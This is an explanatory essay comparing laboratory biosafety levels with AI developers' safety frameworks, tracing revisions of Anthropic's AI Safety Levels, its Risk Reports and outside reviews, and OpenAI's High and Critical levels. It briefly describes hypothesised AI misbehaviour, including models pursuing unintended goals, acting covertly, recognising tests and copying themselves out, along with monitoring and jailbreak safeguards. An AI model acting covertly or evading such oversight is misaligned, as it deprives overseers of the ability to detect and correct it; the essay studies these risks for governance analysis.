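The 1984 manual combined the two lines of work. Its four biosafety levels parallel P1 to P4 and fit the criteria of the older agent classes, but they apply to infectious organisms in general. The manual was advisory. According to the record of the first edition, CDC's *Biosafety in microbiological and biomedical laboratories* (1984), laboratories should assess their own organisms and activities and should not treat the recommendations as "a universal and generic code applicable to all situations", though many later treated them roughly that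 way.

### Risk groups rank organisms

Biosafety specialists use a second four-step scale, the risk groups, to classify the organisms themselves. As Garbuglia and colleagues summarise the scale, Risk Group 1 agents don't cause disease in healthy adults. Risk Group 2 agents cause disease that is rarely serious and often treatable. Risk Group 3 agents cause serious or lethal disease that may be treatable, and there is usually no treatment or vaccine for Risk Group 4 agents.

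The groups also combine individual risk with community risk. Individual risk rises through the first three groups while community risk stays low, and in Risk Group 4 both are high. A virus that rarely causes serious illness but could spread to millions does not clearly fit any of the groups.

Risk groups and biosafety levels both run from 1 to 4, but a Risk Group 3 organism does not always need a BSL-3 laboratory. For example, the bacterium that causes scrub typhus, a disease spread by mites, belongs to Risk Group 3. According to *Laboratory-acquired Scrub Typhus and Murine Typhus Infections*, US guidance recommends BSL-2 for procedures that don't grow the bacterium and BSL-3 for other work with infectious material. A worker is much less likely to be exposed in the first kind of work.

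Some work falls between two levels. A 1988 government statement on HIV, reprinted by the National Research Council, recommends BSL-2 for patients' samples and BSL-3 for industrial-scale production. For producing the virus in research quantities, it recommends a BSL-2 building with BSL-3 practices and equipment. Unlike SAE, some biosafety specialists accept in-between levels, and they call this combination "BSL-2+".

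The HIV statement also shows that a laboratory's level doesn't indicate how much risk remains. In 1987, two workers in HIV production laboratories turned out to have caught the virus, although both laboratories were BSL-3. One had punctured a finger while cleaning equipment. The other remembered no accident, and investigators thought the most likely cause was unnoticed contact between contaminated fluid and the skin.

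### Why the World Health Organization changed its manual

The World Health Organization (WHO) has published its own *Laboratory biosafety manual* since 1983, and many countries have based national rules on it. Earlier editions described both risk groups and biosafety levels. WHO wrote in the foreword to the fourth edition (2020) that this had misled people into thinking that an organism's risk group determines which biosafety level a laboratory needs. The actual risk also depends on the procedure and the staff's competence.

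The 2020 manual therefore starts with an assessment of the particular work. The laboratory considers how an exposure could happen, how likely it is and how bad the consequences would be, then decides whether the risk is acceptable. Every laboratory must meet the "core requirements". If the risk is still too high, the laboratory adds "heightened control measures" to address it. "Maximum containment measures" are for work that could have catastrophic consequences.

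WHO still uses three ordered tiers. The main change is in the middle tier, where a laboratory can choose the measures its work needs instead of adopting a complete package. The manual's threshold is also explicitly about residual risk, since a laboratory moves up when the core requirements leave an unacceptable risk.

WHO (2021) used COVID-19 to illustrate the reasoning. People ran rapid tests outside laboratories but isolated the live virus under heightened control measures. A single level for the virus would have been far too strict for the tests or too lax for the isolation work.

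Cost was another reason. WHO wanted countries with little money to be able to run safe laboratories, and a country that builds a BSL-3 facility for work that doesn't need one has less to spend on training, which may well prevent more infections. WHO cites a review in which human factors caused most recent laboratory infections. Garbuglia and colleagues similarly report that procedural errors by staff accounted for 69 per cent of 309 infections and escapes between 2000 and 2021.

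### What specialists said for and against

Specialists have mostly supported the principle. The scrub typhus paper, written while WHO was preparing its revision, used reports of past infections to argue that some small-scale work with the bacterium could safely move to BSL-2 laboratories. It proposed keeping the stricter level's protective clothing and practices where the work warranted them. *An 8-step procedure-specific risk framework enables reproducible biosafety level assignment* (Cena-Diez, 2026) compared ten official documents from WHO, the United States, the EU and Spain, and found that all of them rejected automatic matching, at least implicitly. Such matching can waste money on unnecessary containment, or leave workers with too little protection when a procedure is more hazardous than the organism's group suggests.

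The objections are mainly about applying the principle. Cena-Diez complains that the guidance leaves each institution to work out how to do this, and that many decisions are still based on the organism. Two careful laboratories could therefore assign different containment to the same work. This inconsistency is also the main weakness of judging AI systems by scenarios instead of by the EU's fixed lists.

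Cena-Diez proposes an eight-step method that assigns a biosafety level based on both the risk group and the exposure a laboratory procedure creates. The method is meant to correct a rigid scale, but it also adds a level to it, a formally defined BSL-2+. In six worked cases, the results agreed with WHO and US recommendations, but Cena-Diez chose the cases. He has not yet tested whether the method solves the problem it is meant to solve, which is that assessors at different institutions can reach different answers.

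The new approach also relies more heavily on risk assessment, which laboratories sometimes do badly. WHO's own manual lists inadequate or ignored risk assessments among the causes of past exposures. Garbuglia and colleagues cite a survey in which only about 43 per cent of students correctly answered questions about laboratory ventilation, compared with 69 per cent of laboratory workers. A fixed level is often wasteful, but it protects people even when the local assessor is inexperienced or in a hurry.

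American policy keeps the levels but gives more weight to risk assessment. The foreword to CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* names "protocol-driven risk assessment" as the core principle. It adds that the manual is not meant as regulation but acknowledges that some people use it that way.

A draft NIH policy from August 2026 uses the risk groups differently, to determine who can approve lower containment for a project. At present, a biosafety committee needs NIH approval before it lowers containment for any project the rules cover. The proposal, set out in NIH's *Draft Policy Table of Changes* (2026), would let the committee decide by itself for Risk Group 2 organisms but require NIH approval for first requests involving Groups 3 and 4. This seems a sensible use of a coarse scale, because a mistake about who should review a project does less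 harm than a mistake about how to contain it.

### What AI lacked in 2023

When AI companies began writing safety levels in 2023, they could copy the form of the biosafety scheme but not the knowledge behind it. The 1984 manual listed real organisms at every level and described the laboratory infections that particular organisms had already caused, their hazards, and the recommended precautions. The upper AI levels described abilities that no model yet had, so nobody could check the precautions against a real example.

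Scientists at Asilomar had faced a similar problem when they had to plan containment for organisms that nobody had made. But those organisms would be built from known ones, which microbiologists had worked with for decades. AI developers could rely less on experience, because a larger model could gain abilities that its predecessor lacked and that testers might not think to look for.

Biosafety also had accident records, although they were poorer than its reputation suggests. For a survey published in 1951, Sulkin and Pike sent questionnaires to 5,000 laboratories and found 1,342 infections, only a third of which had appeared in the scientific literature. By 1976 the total had reached 3,921. Fewer than a fifth of these infections followed a known accident, so researchers often had to guess the cause. They also seldom knew how many people had done the same work without falling ill, so infection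 rates were hard to calculate.

Even incomplete records let specialists correct their mistakes. The 1984 manual stated that laboratories had not been shown to threaten the surrounding community, partly because none of 109 infections recorded at CDC between 1947 and 1973 had spread to relatives or neighbours. Later events made that claim hard to maintain. Garbuglia and colleagues describe a 2019 brucellosis outbreak in Lanzhou, China, which followed the use of expired disinfectant and led to 10,528 reported cases. They also list an escape of the SARS virus from a BSL-4 laboratory in Taiwan in 2003.

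Public databases of AI incidents existed in 2023, but they relied largely on news reports and covered harms such as car crashes and wrongful arrests. They contained no series of cases in which a model had helped someone build a biological weapon, so companies had little evidence about which safeguards would work and had to set their thresholds from tests and expert opinion.

The advantage in inspection was real but uneven. American institutions with NIH funding have had biosafety committees since 1976, and these must now include at least two members from outside the institution. The proposed NIH policy would require institutions to report every incident at BSL-3 or BSL-4, including potential exposures, and to post all their incident reports online, even those about minor incidents. Oversight can be weak in other countries. Garbuglia and colleagues found no complete international register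 of high-containment laboratories, and the counts of BSL-4 facilities they cite range from 43 to 110. Of 34 African countries with at least one BSL-3 laboratory, 32 lacked biosafety regulations, legislation or mandatory training requirements. Garbuglia and colleagues want an independent international body to audit high-containment laboratories.

AI had even less outside inspection in 2023. The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 had not yet become law, and outsiders generally needed a developer's permission to test an unreleased model. An inspector would also have had fewer established checks to make. In a BSL-3 laboratory, an inspector can verify that the doors close and that air flows inward, and the current US manual covers yearly tests of the facility. There was no equally established test of whether a model would keep refusing dangerous requests when determined users tried to get around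 its safeguards.

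## Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic modeled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on biosafety levels in September 2023, when it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. ASL-2 was for models that existed then, ASL-3 was for models that could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe, and higher levels were for models that nobody had built yet. After three years and eight revisions, the policy has no ASL-4. The term ASL-3 is still used, but for protections that Anthropic already has in place, mostly against people who want to make chemical or biological weapons.

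| Version | Date | Main change for the levels or thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | "ASL" names both models and safeguards |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | "ASL" names safeguards only |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrower ASL-3 security standard |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | No levels for future models and no implied promise to pause |
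| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated AI research |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | More power over outside reviews for the trust that oversees the company |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Another new threshold for automated AI research |

Anthropic's policy page, last updated on 2 December 2026, still lists version 3.4 as the newest.

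### From kinds of model to sets of safeguards

In the 2023 policy, "ASL-3" could mean either a model with certain dangerous abilities or the protections that such a model needed. This double meaning causes confusion when a model is dangerous in only one field. A model that knows a great deal of virology but can't work alone for ten minutes might count as an ASL-3 model, but it isn't obvious that it needs every ASL-3 safeguard. In October 2024 Anthropic limited the term to safeguards and introduced separate "Capability Thresholds", so that it could match protections to specific abilities "rather than broad model categories". Four years earlier, WHO had addressed a similar confusion between an organism's risk group and a laboratory's biosafety level.

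The October 2024 revision also changed which dangers could lead to ASL-3. Under the first version, a model that could copy itself and keep running without human help would have triggered the higher safeguards automatically. Under the revision, this ability would only prompt more tests and faster preparation. Anthropic explained that it had chosen the original threshold partly as a placeholder while it learned about the threat, and that it no longer thought such a model would need ASL-3. The revision added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development. "ASL-3" therefore refers to a different list of dangers in a 2023 article than in a 2025 one.

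Anthropic also stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and undertook to argue that each model's abilities were far enough below the thresholds. The policy in force in early 2025 allowed Anthropic to release a model in two cases. If the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, ASL-2 was enough. If it had crossed a threshold, Anthropic could release it once the ASL-3 safeguards were in place and a follow-up assessment had confirmed that it needed nothing stronger. The policy had no separate rule for a model that might or might not have crossed a threshold.

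In March 2025 Anthropic wrote that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model can become dangerous in biology long before it can replace an AI researcher, so there may be no single point at which the whole model reaches "Level 4". Anthropic gave this as its reason for dropping a promise to define the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below. It now promised only to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Less than eight weeks later it put its first model under ASL-3, at about the time the old promise would have required tests for ASL-4.

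### ASL-3 and the change of 14 May 2025

ASL-3 has two halves, one against misuse of a released model and one against theft of its weights. In non-binding plans from October 2024, Anthropic described four layers of protection against misuse:

1. Access controls, including checks on partners who need looser safeguards for legitimate work such as safety testing.
2. Classifiers, which are AI programs that score requests and answers in real time so that the company can block dangerous ones.
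3. Slower monitoring, in which a cheap model scans conversations and passes anything suspicious to a more capable one.
4. A rapid response to jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its restrictions. The response includes retraining the classifiers.

The security plans included requiring several people to approve access to the weights, limiting how long that access lasted, and planting fake weights to expose intruders.

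On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers that ASL-3 security has to stop. Its policy had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 of the policy excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised, for instance through blackmail. On 22 May the company released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3.

Anthropic argued that the biological danger at this level comes from large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards, and that a jailbreak that works on almost any question is a likelier route to that than theft. Only a few employees could steal the weights. This reasonably explains where most of the risk lies, but it is less convincing about the worst case, because a single thief could post the weights online and give everyone permanent access to an unguarded copy. The timing also made the change less convincing,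 since outsiders had no good way to tell whether Anthropic had corrected the standard after careful thought or weakened it to fit what was ready. Someone who read in late May that ASL-3 was in force would not have known that the label had stood for stricter commitments two weeks earlier.

When Anthropic announced Opus 4, it wrote that it had not yet determined whether the model had passed the threshold, but that it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model. ASL-2 was only for models well below the threshold, so the company applied ASL-3. The label therefore meant that Anthropic had failed to show that the weaker safeguards were enough. Many people would have misread it as a claim that the model could help a novice build a weapon.

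### The zone of ambiguity

The doubt about Opus 4 persisted. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that some models had clearly approached its thresholds, but that it was still substantially uncertain whether they had passed them. It called this a "zone of ambiguity" and gave biology as the example.

The tests that Anthropic can run quickly mostly measure how much biology a model knows. Failing them is useful evidence of low risk, because a model can't teach material it doesn't know. But Claude models now pass most of these tests, and passing proves much less. Making a weapon also requires skill with equipment and the ability to work out why an experiment failed, and a written test can't show whether a model could help a beginner with that. Anthropic could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either.

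One remedy is to observe people attempting the tasks. Anthropic supported an extensive trial in a wet laboratory, where people handle real biological materials, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A nine-month trial that started with Opus 4 on its release would have ended after the releases of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so a reassuring result would have applied to a model that many customers had already replaced.

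This problem is harder than the measurement error around the cutoff of 70. The regulator could reduce that error by repeating the test and averaging the scores. Repeating a virology quiz would also make the result more precise, but the quiz would still measure the wrong thing.

Anthropic dealt with the doubt by applying the safeguards anyway, which served its own users about as well as a definite finding would have. But the company had also hoped that once a model reached a threshold, it could take the evidence to governments and competitors and persuade them to act as well. It admitted that "We can't rule it out" was a weak argument for asking others to accept burdens.

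### The incentive not to declare a threshold crossed

When the evidence is unclear, decision-makers are under pressure to avoid a finding that would trigger burdensome requirements. GovAI reports that Anthropic gave this as one of its reasons for rewriting the policy. Declaring that a higher threshold had been crossed would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it, and the public could have got a misleading picture of the risk.

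This can happen without anyone lying. Suppose ten researchers split five to five over mixed results. If a "yes" would delay the launch by months and a "no" would let it go ahead, somebody will probably suggest one more test.

The ASL-3 decision counts against the most cynical version of this worry, since Anthropic chose the more burdensome reading of unclear evidence. But by its own account the burden of ASL-3 was manageable, and that of the next threshold might not have been. Under the old policy, a model reached "AI R&D-4" if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company would then have had to set out the main risks of the model pursuing goals of its own and explain how it had reduced them.

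On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy replaced that threshold with one that, according to GovAI, matches the old AI R&D-5, the next level up. The timing looks convenient for Anthropic, but it also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This was close to what it would have had to do if it had found that the model crossed AI R&D-4. Outsiders still can't tell how much those requirements influenced its determination.

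### What people expected of ASL-4

Many people took the levels as a promise to stop training under certain conditions. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described the old policy as a "binary trigger", under which Anthropic would halt training at a set level of ability unless it was sure the model was safe. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the change to the policy broke promises that many people had relied on "when making important decisions". They had grounds for their reading, because in the first sentence of version 2.2 Anthropic called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

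Anthropic had described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but deliberately left ASL-4 and everything above it "largely undefined", because it could not yet specify safeguards for models several generations away. Security was the clearest part of ASL-4. GovAI equates the ASL-4 security standard with Security Level 4 from the research organisation RAND, which is meant to protect model weights from hostile states. Anthropic also envisaged misuse safeguards that would hold up even against governments at some of the later thresholds, but it had not worked out what they would be. In 2024 a reader could tell that ASL-4 would be stricter than ASL-3 but could not have checked whether a given model met it.

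The old policy also had an escape clause in a footnote. According to GovAI, the 2023 version covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to prevent. The second version was much broader, and ordinary competition could easily trigger it. If another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, and would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to act.

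People remembered the promise as firmer than the text made it. The company could suspend it if a rival was careless, and nobody had yet written down what it would require at ASL-4. The missing requirements were easy to overlook because ASL-4 followed ASL-3 in the numbering and looked just as settled.

### What version 3.0 kept

Anthropic considered keeping the levels by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to satisfy, but rejected the idea as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Under those definitions, the levels would have required little, and most readers would not have noticed. Anthropic had also concluded that it could not meet a rigorous version alone, citing RAND's judgment that Security Level 5, which is supposed to withstand the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible".

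In version 3.0, Anthropic promised to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. For models that could help create new kinds of biological or chemical weapons, it promised protections that are at least as strong and cover more kinds of request. It moved security against hostile states to its recommendations for the whole industry. GovAI notes that Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear risks and mentions of cyber operations from the policy without giving a reason.

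Anthropic still promises to delay development and release in two situations. In the first, it has built or will soon build a model that can dramatically speed up research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, and it will delay until its own precautions match theirs. A single competitor can therefore void either promise, by being close to having such a model in the first case or by having one without a strong safety argument in the second. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

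Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected some people to be upset about the move away from "hard commitments". But he wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned in it that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. He granted that it had been "easy to get the impression" that the company was making commitments it could not later abandon. According to GovAI, he also stressed how much effort the ASL-3 protections had taken and thought sufficient regulation was unlikely.

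Karnofsky is right about the text, but Anthropic put the commitment in the opening sentence and the exception in a footnote, and it could have predicted that people would remember the commitment rather than the exception. GovAI similarly complains that the company gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it.

GovAI's first reaction to version 3.0 was rather negative. It thought Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, whereas admitting a high risk in a report and defending the release anyway will attract much less attention. GovAI was also concerned that other companies, many of which had modelled their policies on Anthropic's, would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. Because Anthropic blamed a lack of collective action, GovAI wanted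 it to push harder for regulation. GovAI also listed promises that Anthropic could still easily have made alone, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before it releases models above a certain capability.

GovAI came to a more favourable view after comparing the realistic alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which in the company's view would have meant losing its place at the frontier and its ability to do safety research. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that each release added only a little risk. Or it could have dropped the promise openly and offered something else. GovAI preferred the open change, partly because it had never thought a pause likely. This is a good argument if Anthropic would not have paused, but nobody will now find out whether it would have.

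Anthropic instead offered more disclosure, through a list of public safety goals and regular Risk Reports. The goals are easier to check than ASL-4 was. One was to develop an in-house method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders who earn rewards for reporting them through its bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, after building an automated system and comparing it with several months of bounties. However, Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and declared success itself, which is the kind of arrangement GovAI called "grading its own homework".

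The argument was still going in October 2026. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an exchange in which Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, listed the abandoned commitments among Anthropic's failings. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defended the new policy as necessary for flexibility and pointed to costly decisions the company had made for safety, including delaying the Mythos model.

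### Risk Reports and their reviewers

A Risk Report is a written argument about residual risk. Anthropic has to publish one every three to six months, covering its released models and the riskier ones it uses only internally. In an October 2025 trial run, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of its models taking harmful action on their own was "very low, but not fully negligible".

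Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight numbered claims about misalignment (models pursuing goals that their developers didn't intend). The first is that the models probably lack strong covert abilities, meaning that they couldn't do much harm unnoticed. Others are that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that safeguards would probably prevent many of the possible catastrophes. The company also lists ways it could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than it believes.

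*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's post about the same report, highlights its disclosure of an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that guard against known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic had not noticed earlier. Classifiers are a central part of ASL-3, but Anthropic called its protections ASL-3 throughout those months, so the label could not have revealed the gap.

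METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, has tested several of these arguments. It reviewed the pilot report in 2025 and then part of the first Risk Report, from February 2026, in which Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from AI automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) said that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. By May, METR (2026) had published an updated review and expected Anthropic to change the public report along the lines they had discussed. If Anthropic had published only a level, such as "ASL-3", METR could have disagreed with it but would have had no reasoning to check for errors.

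Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which covers the August report, on 20 October. Their best guess was that the company was right and the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

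Their reason for agreeing matters more than the agreement. A model that is safe because its developer has trained and contained it well may stay safe as it improves, but if it is safe because it isn't yet good enough at causing harm in secret, the next model may not be. The word "low" covers both situations. The written argument made it possible to ask which one applies, which anyone planning for 2027 needs to know.

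The review also warrants caution. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, although it redacted nothing and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. Examples in the internal version led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a careful reader of the published argument would have been too reassured.

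Written arguments are also harder to compare than levels. In September, Cotra (2026) complained in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't make standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify. A Risk Report is structured, but another company could divide up the problem differently and reach the same verdict through an argument that nobody could compare with Anthropic's.

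The reports also use a scale. Between February and August, their rating of misalignment risk rose from "very low" to "low". These are also ordered, named classes, but they describe residual risk, which is what most readers wanted to know. Version 3.4 attaches no new duty to that step, whereas a company that moved from ASL-2 to ASL-3 had to build new safeguards.

### A threshold met without a model

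Anthropic has kept capability thresholds, and the one for automated AI research has been the hardest to define. Under version 3.0, a model would meet this threshold if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers were unsure whether this meant doubling the pace of progress or doubling researchers' productivity. In version 3.1, Anthropic specified the pace of progress.

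In the current text's worked example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a year, for a combined factor of 9. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, which gives a factor of 9 × 9 = 81 rather than 18. AI's contribution to the research must also plausibly explain much of the doubling.

In July Anthropic addressed another case, in which AI only offsets a slowdown. If progress would have slowed from a factor of 9 a year to a factor of 3 without AI's help, and AI keeps it at 9, then AI has doubled the rate, because it fits two years of the slower progress (3 × 3) into one. Anthropic would not count the threshold as met, because overall progress is no faster than before. It admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

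Four months later, on 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock market launch that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the company based this on how fast its work was advancing overall and on its expectations for later models, and not on anything it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, the company had written in the documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true, as Zinner points out, because the policy counts a doubling that the company either observes or expects.

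In 2023, Anthropic assigned levels to models. One threshold now describes the speed of a company's research, so by November 2026 Anthropic had crossed it even though, in its judgment, none of its released models had. This makes it unclear when the policy requires outside review. Review of a Risk Report is compulsory if the report has significant redactions and covers a model past this threshold. If no existing model is past it, that rule may not apply yet, but in its table of planned measures Anthropic promises outside review at the threshold without mentioning a particular model.

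The announcement fits the company's earlier argument about incentives, because Anthropic made a positive finding after such a finding no longer threatened to stop its work. This is a single case, though, and there are other explanations. AI may have become much better at research, and a company selling shares has legal reasons to tell investors about something this important.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published five days before the filing, METR found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The reviewers still agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models had been low. The two findings are compatible because a warning threshold should be crossed before the danger arrives.

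This time the reviewers saw far more evidence, including extensive data that the public has not seen. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and to say that redactions existed. The zone of ambiguity remained after the levels ended, since METR reported that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to put it together.

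On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Version 3.4 of its policy always allows such a pause but doesn't require one outside the two situations that concern competitors. The policy therefore doesn't determine when the pause must end.

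## OpenAI's High and Critical levels

Unlike Anthropic, which narrowed its levels to describe only safeguards, OpenAI narrowed its levels to describe only abilities. It made this change in April 2025, when the second version of its Preparedness Framework replaced the first, from December 2023. When OpenAI released a Critical model in September 2026, someone who remembered only the first version could easily have thought the company was breaking its own rule.

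### Two scores for every model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) committed the company to scoring its models in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each model would get two scores in each area, on a four-level scale from low to critical. Testers would first examine the model without safeguards, which the framework calls "mitigations", and would include versions specially trained for the misuse in question. They would then repeat the tests with the mitigations in place.

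OpenAI used a model's risk score before mitigation to decide how to secure it, because a thief would get the model without its safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if its score after mitigation was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that score was high or below. Work that made a model safer could continue whatever the score.

In a made-up scorecard in the document, a model that can write as persuasively as a typical opinion piece scores medium for persuasion before mitigations. With mitigations, it is no more persuasive than a low-quality article and scores low.

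Rerunning the tests shows a safeguard's effect only if the safeguard changes what the model will do. OpenAI also counted releasing a model only to trusted parties as a possible mitigation, which lowers the risk without altering the model, so the test results would stay the same. The levels already described ability in 2023, but OpenAI was using them to express risk, for which they were poorly suited.

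The limits were still current in February 2025, when OpenAI (2025) restated them in an update on its voluntary commitments. The company replaced them two months later.

### What each version permits

In the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI separated capability from safeguards. Testers estimate the most a determined attacker could get out of a model, using a version that almost never refuses. That estimate determines whether the model is High or Critical. A separate report covers the safeguards, and OpenAI decides whether they are good enough without assigning them a level. OpenAI explained in the change log that reducing risk "generally does not require reducing capability".

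| Question | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What does the level describe? | Risk, before and after safeguards | Ability, whatever the safeguards |
| Can OpenAI release a High model? | No, if it is still high after safeguards | Yes, once safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk |
| Can OpenAI develop a High model further? | Yes | Yes, with suitable security |
| Can OpenAI release a Critical model? | No, if it is still above medium after safeguards | Yes, once safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk |
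| Can OpenAI develop a Critical model further? | No, if it is still critical after safeguards | Yes, with sufficient safeguards, but it must halt until it has specified them |

The wording has changed more than what OpenAI may do. Suppose a model is critical without safeguards, and its safeguards bring the risk down to medium as the 2023 text defined it. OpenAI could release that model under either version, but its deciding score in 2023 would have been "medium", and its label today would be "Critical". The newer label sounds worse but is arguably more useful to outsiders, because it reflects the risk they would face if the safeguards failed or somebody stole the weights.

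The 2025 version drops a written target. Under the old rules, a model with its safeguards in place had to fit the published definition of medium. Now the safeguards have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the company's Safety Advisory Group judges whether they do. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, called the standard for High "super vague", because sufficiently minimising the risk would be the right aim for any dangerous ability. It also welcomed the new attention to the danger of misaligned models inside the company, which the 2023 version covered in one sentence.

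Another criticism in the post was that the new version lacked accountability, and the passages on outside checks support this. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that independent third parties would audit its scores and mitigations. In 2025 it promised outside testing of a model's abilities only if it thinks a release warrants such testing, and "when available and feasible".

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which announced the revision, presented the change as a simplification to two clear thresholds with specific commitments attached. This is a fair description of the thresholds but a less fair one of the commitments, which depend on the word "sufficiently".

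Much as Anthropic had, OpenAI allowed itself to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions are stricter than the ones in Anthropic's old footnote. OpenAI did not invoke the clause when it announced and released Astra.

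### The thresholds moved as well

Critical also covers different abilities in the two versions, and in cybersecurity it became easier to reach. The 2023 definition required working attacks on previously unknown flaws "across all software projects", without human help. The 2025 definition requires the same only in "many hardened real-world critical systems". In both versions, a model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target from a general instruction.

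The Critical level for biology became harder to reach. In 2023, a model was Critical if it could enable anyone to create a known threat. OpenAI dropped that criterion in 2025, so the same model would now be High unless it could also help experts create dangerous new threats or do all the laboratory work by itself. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. A model that could copy itself out of the company's computers had also been Critical, but self-replication is now a research topic with no threshold.

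Early readers had wanted lower thresholds. *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, praised the company for tying release and development to test results in advance, and hoped that the finished version would lower the thresholds. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, on Mowshowitz's blog, also welcomed the document but said that "Critical thresholds seem too high". OpenAI later lowered its thresholds for cybersecurity, roughly as these readers had wanted, but raised them for biology.

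On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that shows how it complies with Californian and European law and gives the abilities a second set of names. Tier 3 for cyber attacks repeats the definition of Critical almost word for word, and Tier 2 repeats much of High. But the new framework covers harms starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the Preparedness Framework covers thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The new framework also covers harmful manipulation, which is closely related to the persuasion risks that OpenAI had removed from the Preparedness Framework a year earlier.

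### 7 August: "cannot rule out"

The 2023 framework describes a hypothetical case similar to what later happened. Staff discover a better way of prompting a model and forecast that the next model will reach the Critical level for cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI stops training the new model until mitigations are ready, and outside auditors confirm that the mitigations work before development continues.

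The actual warning was much shorter. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It said it had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and tests from "over the past few days". OpenAI's earlier models, including Astra's predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High.

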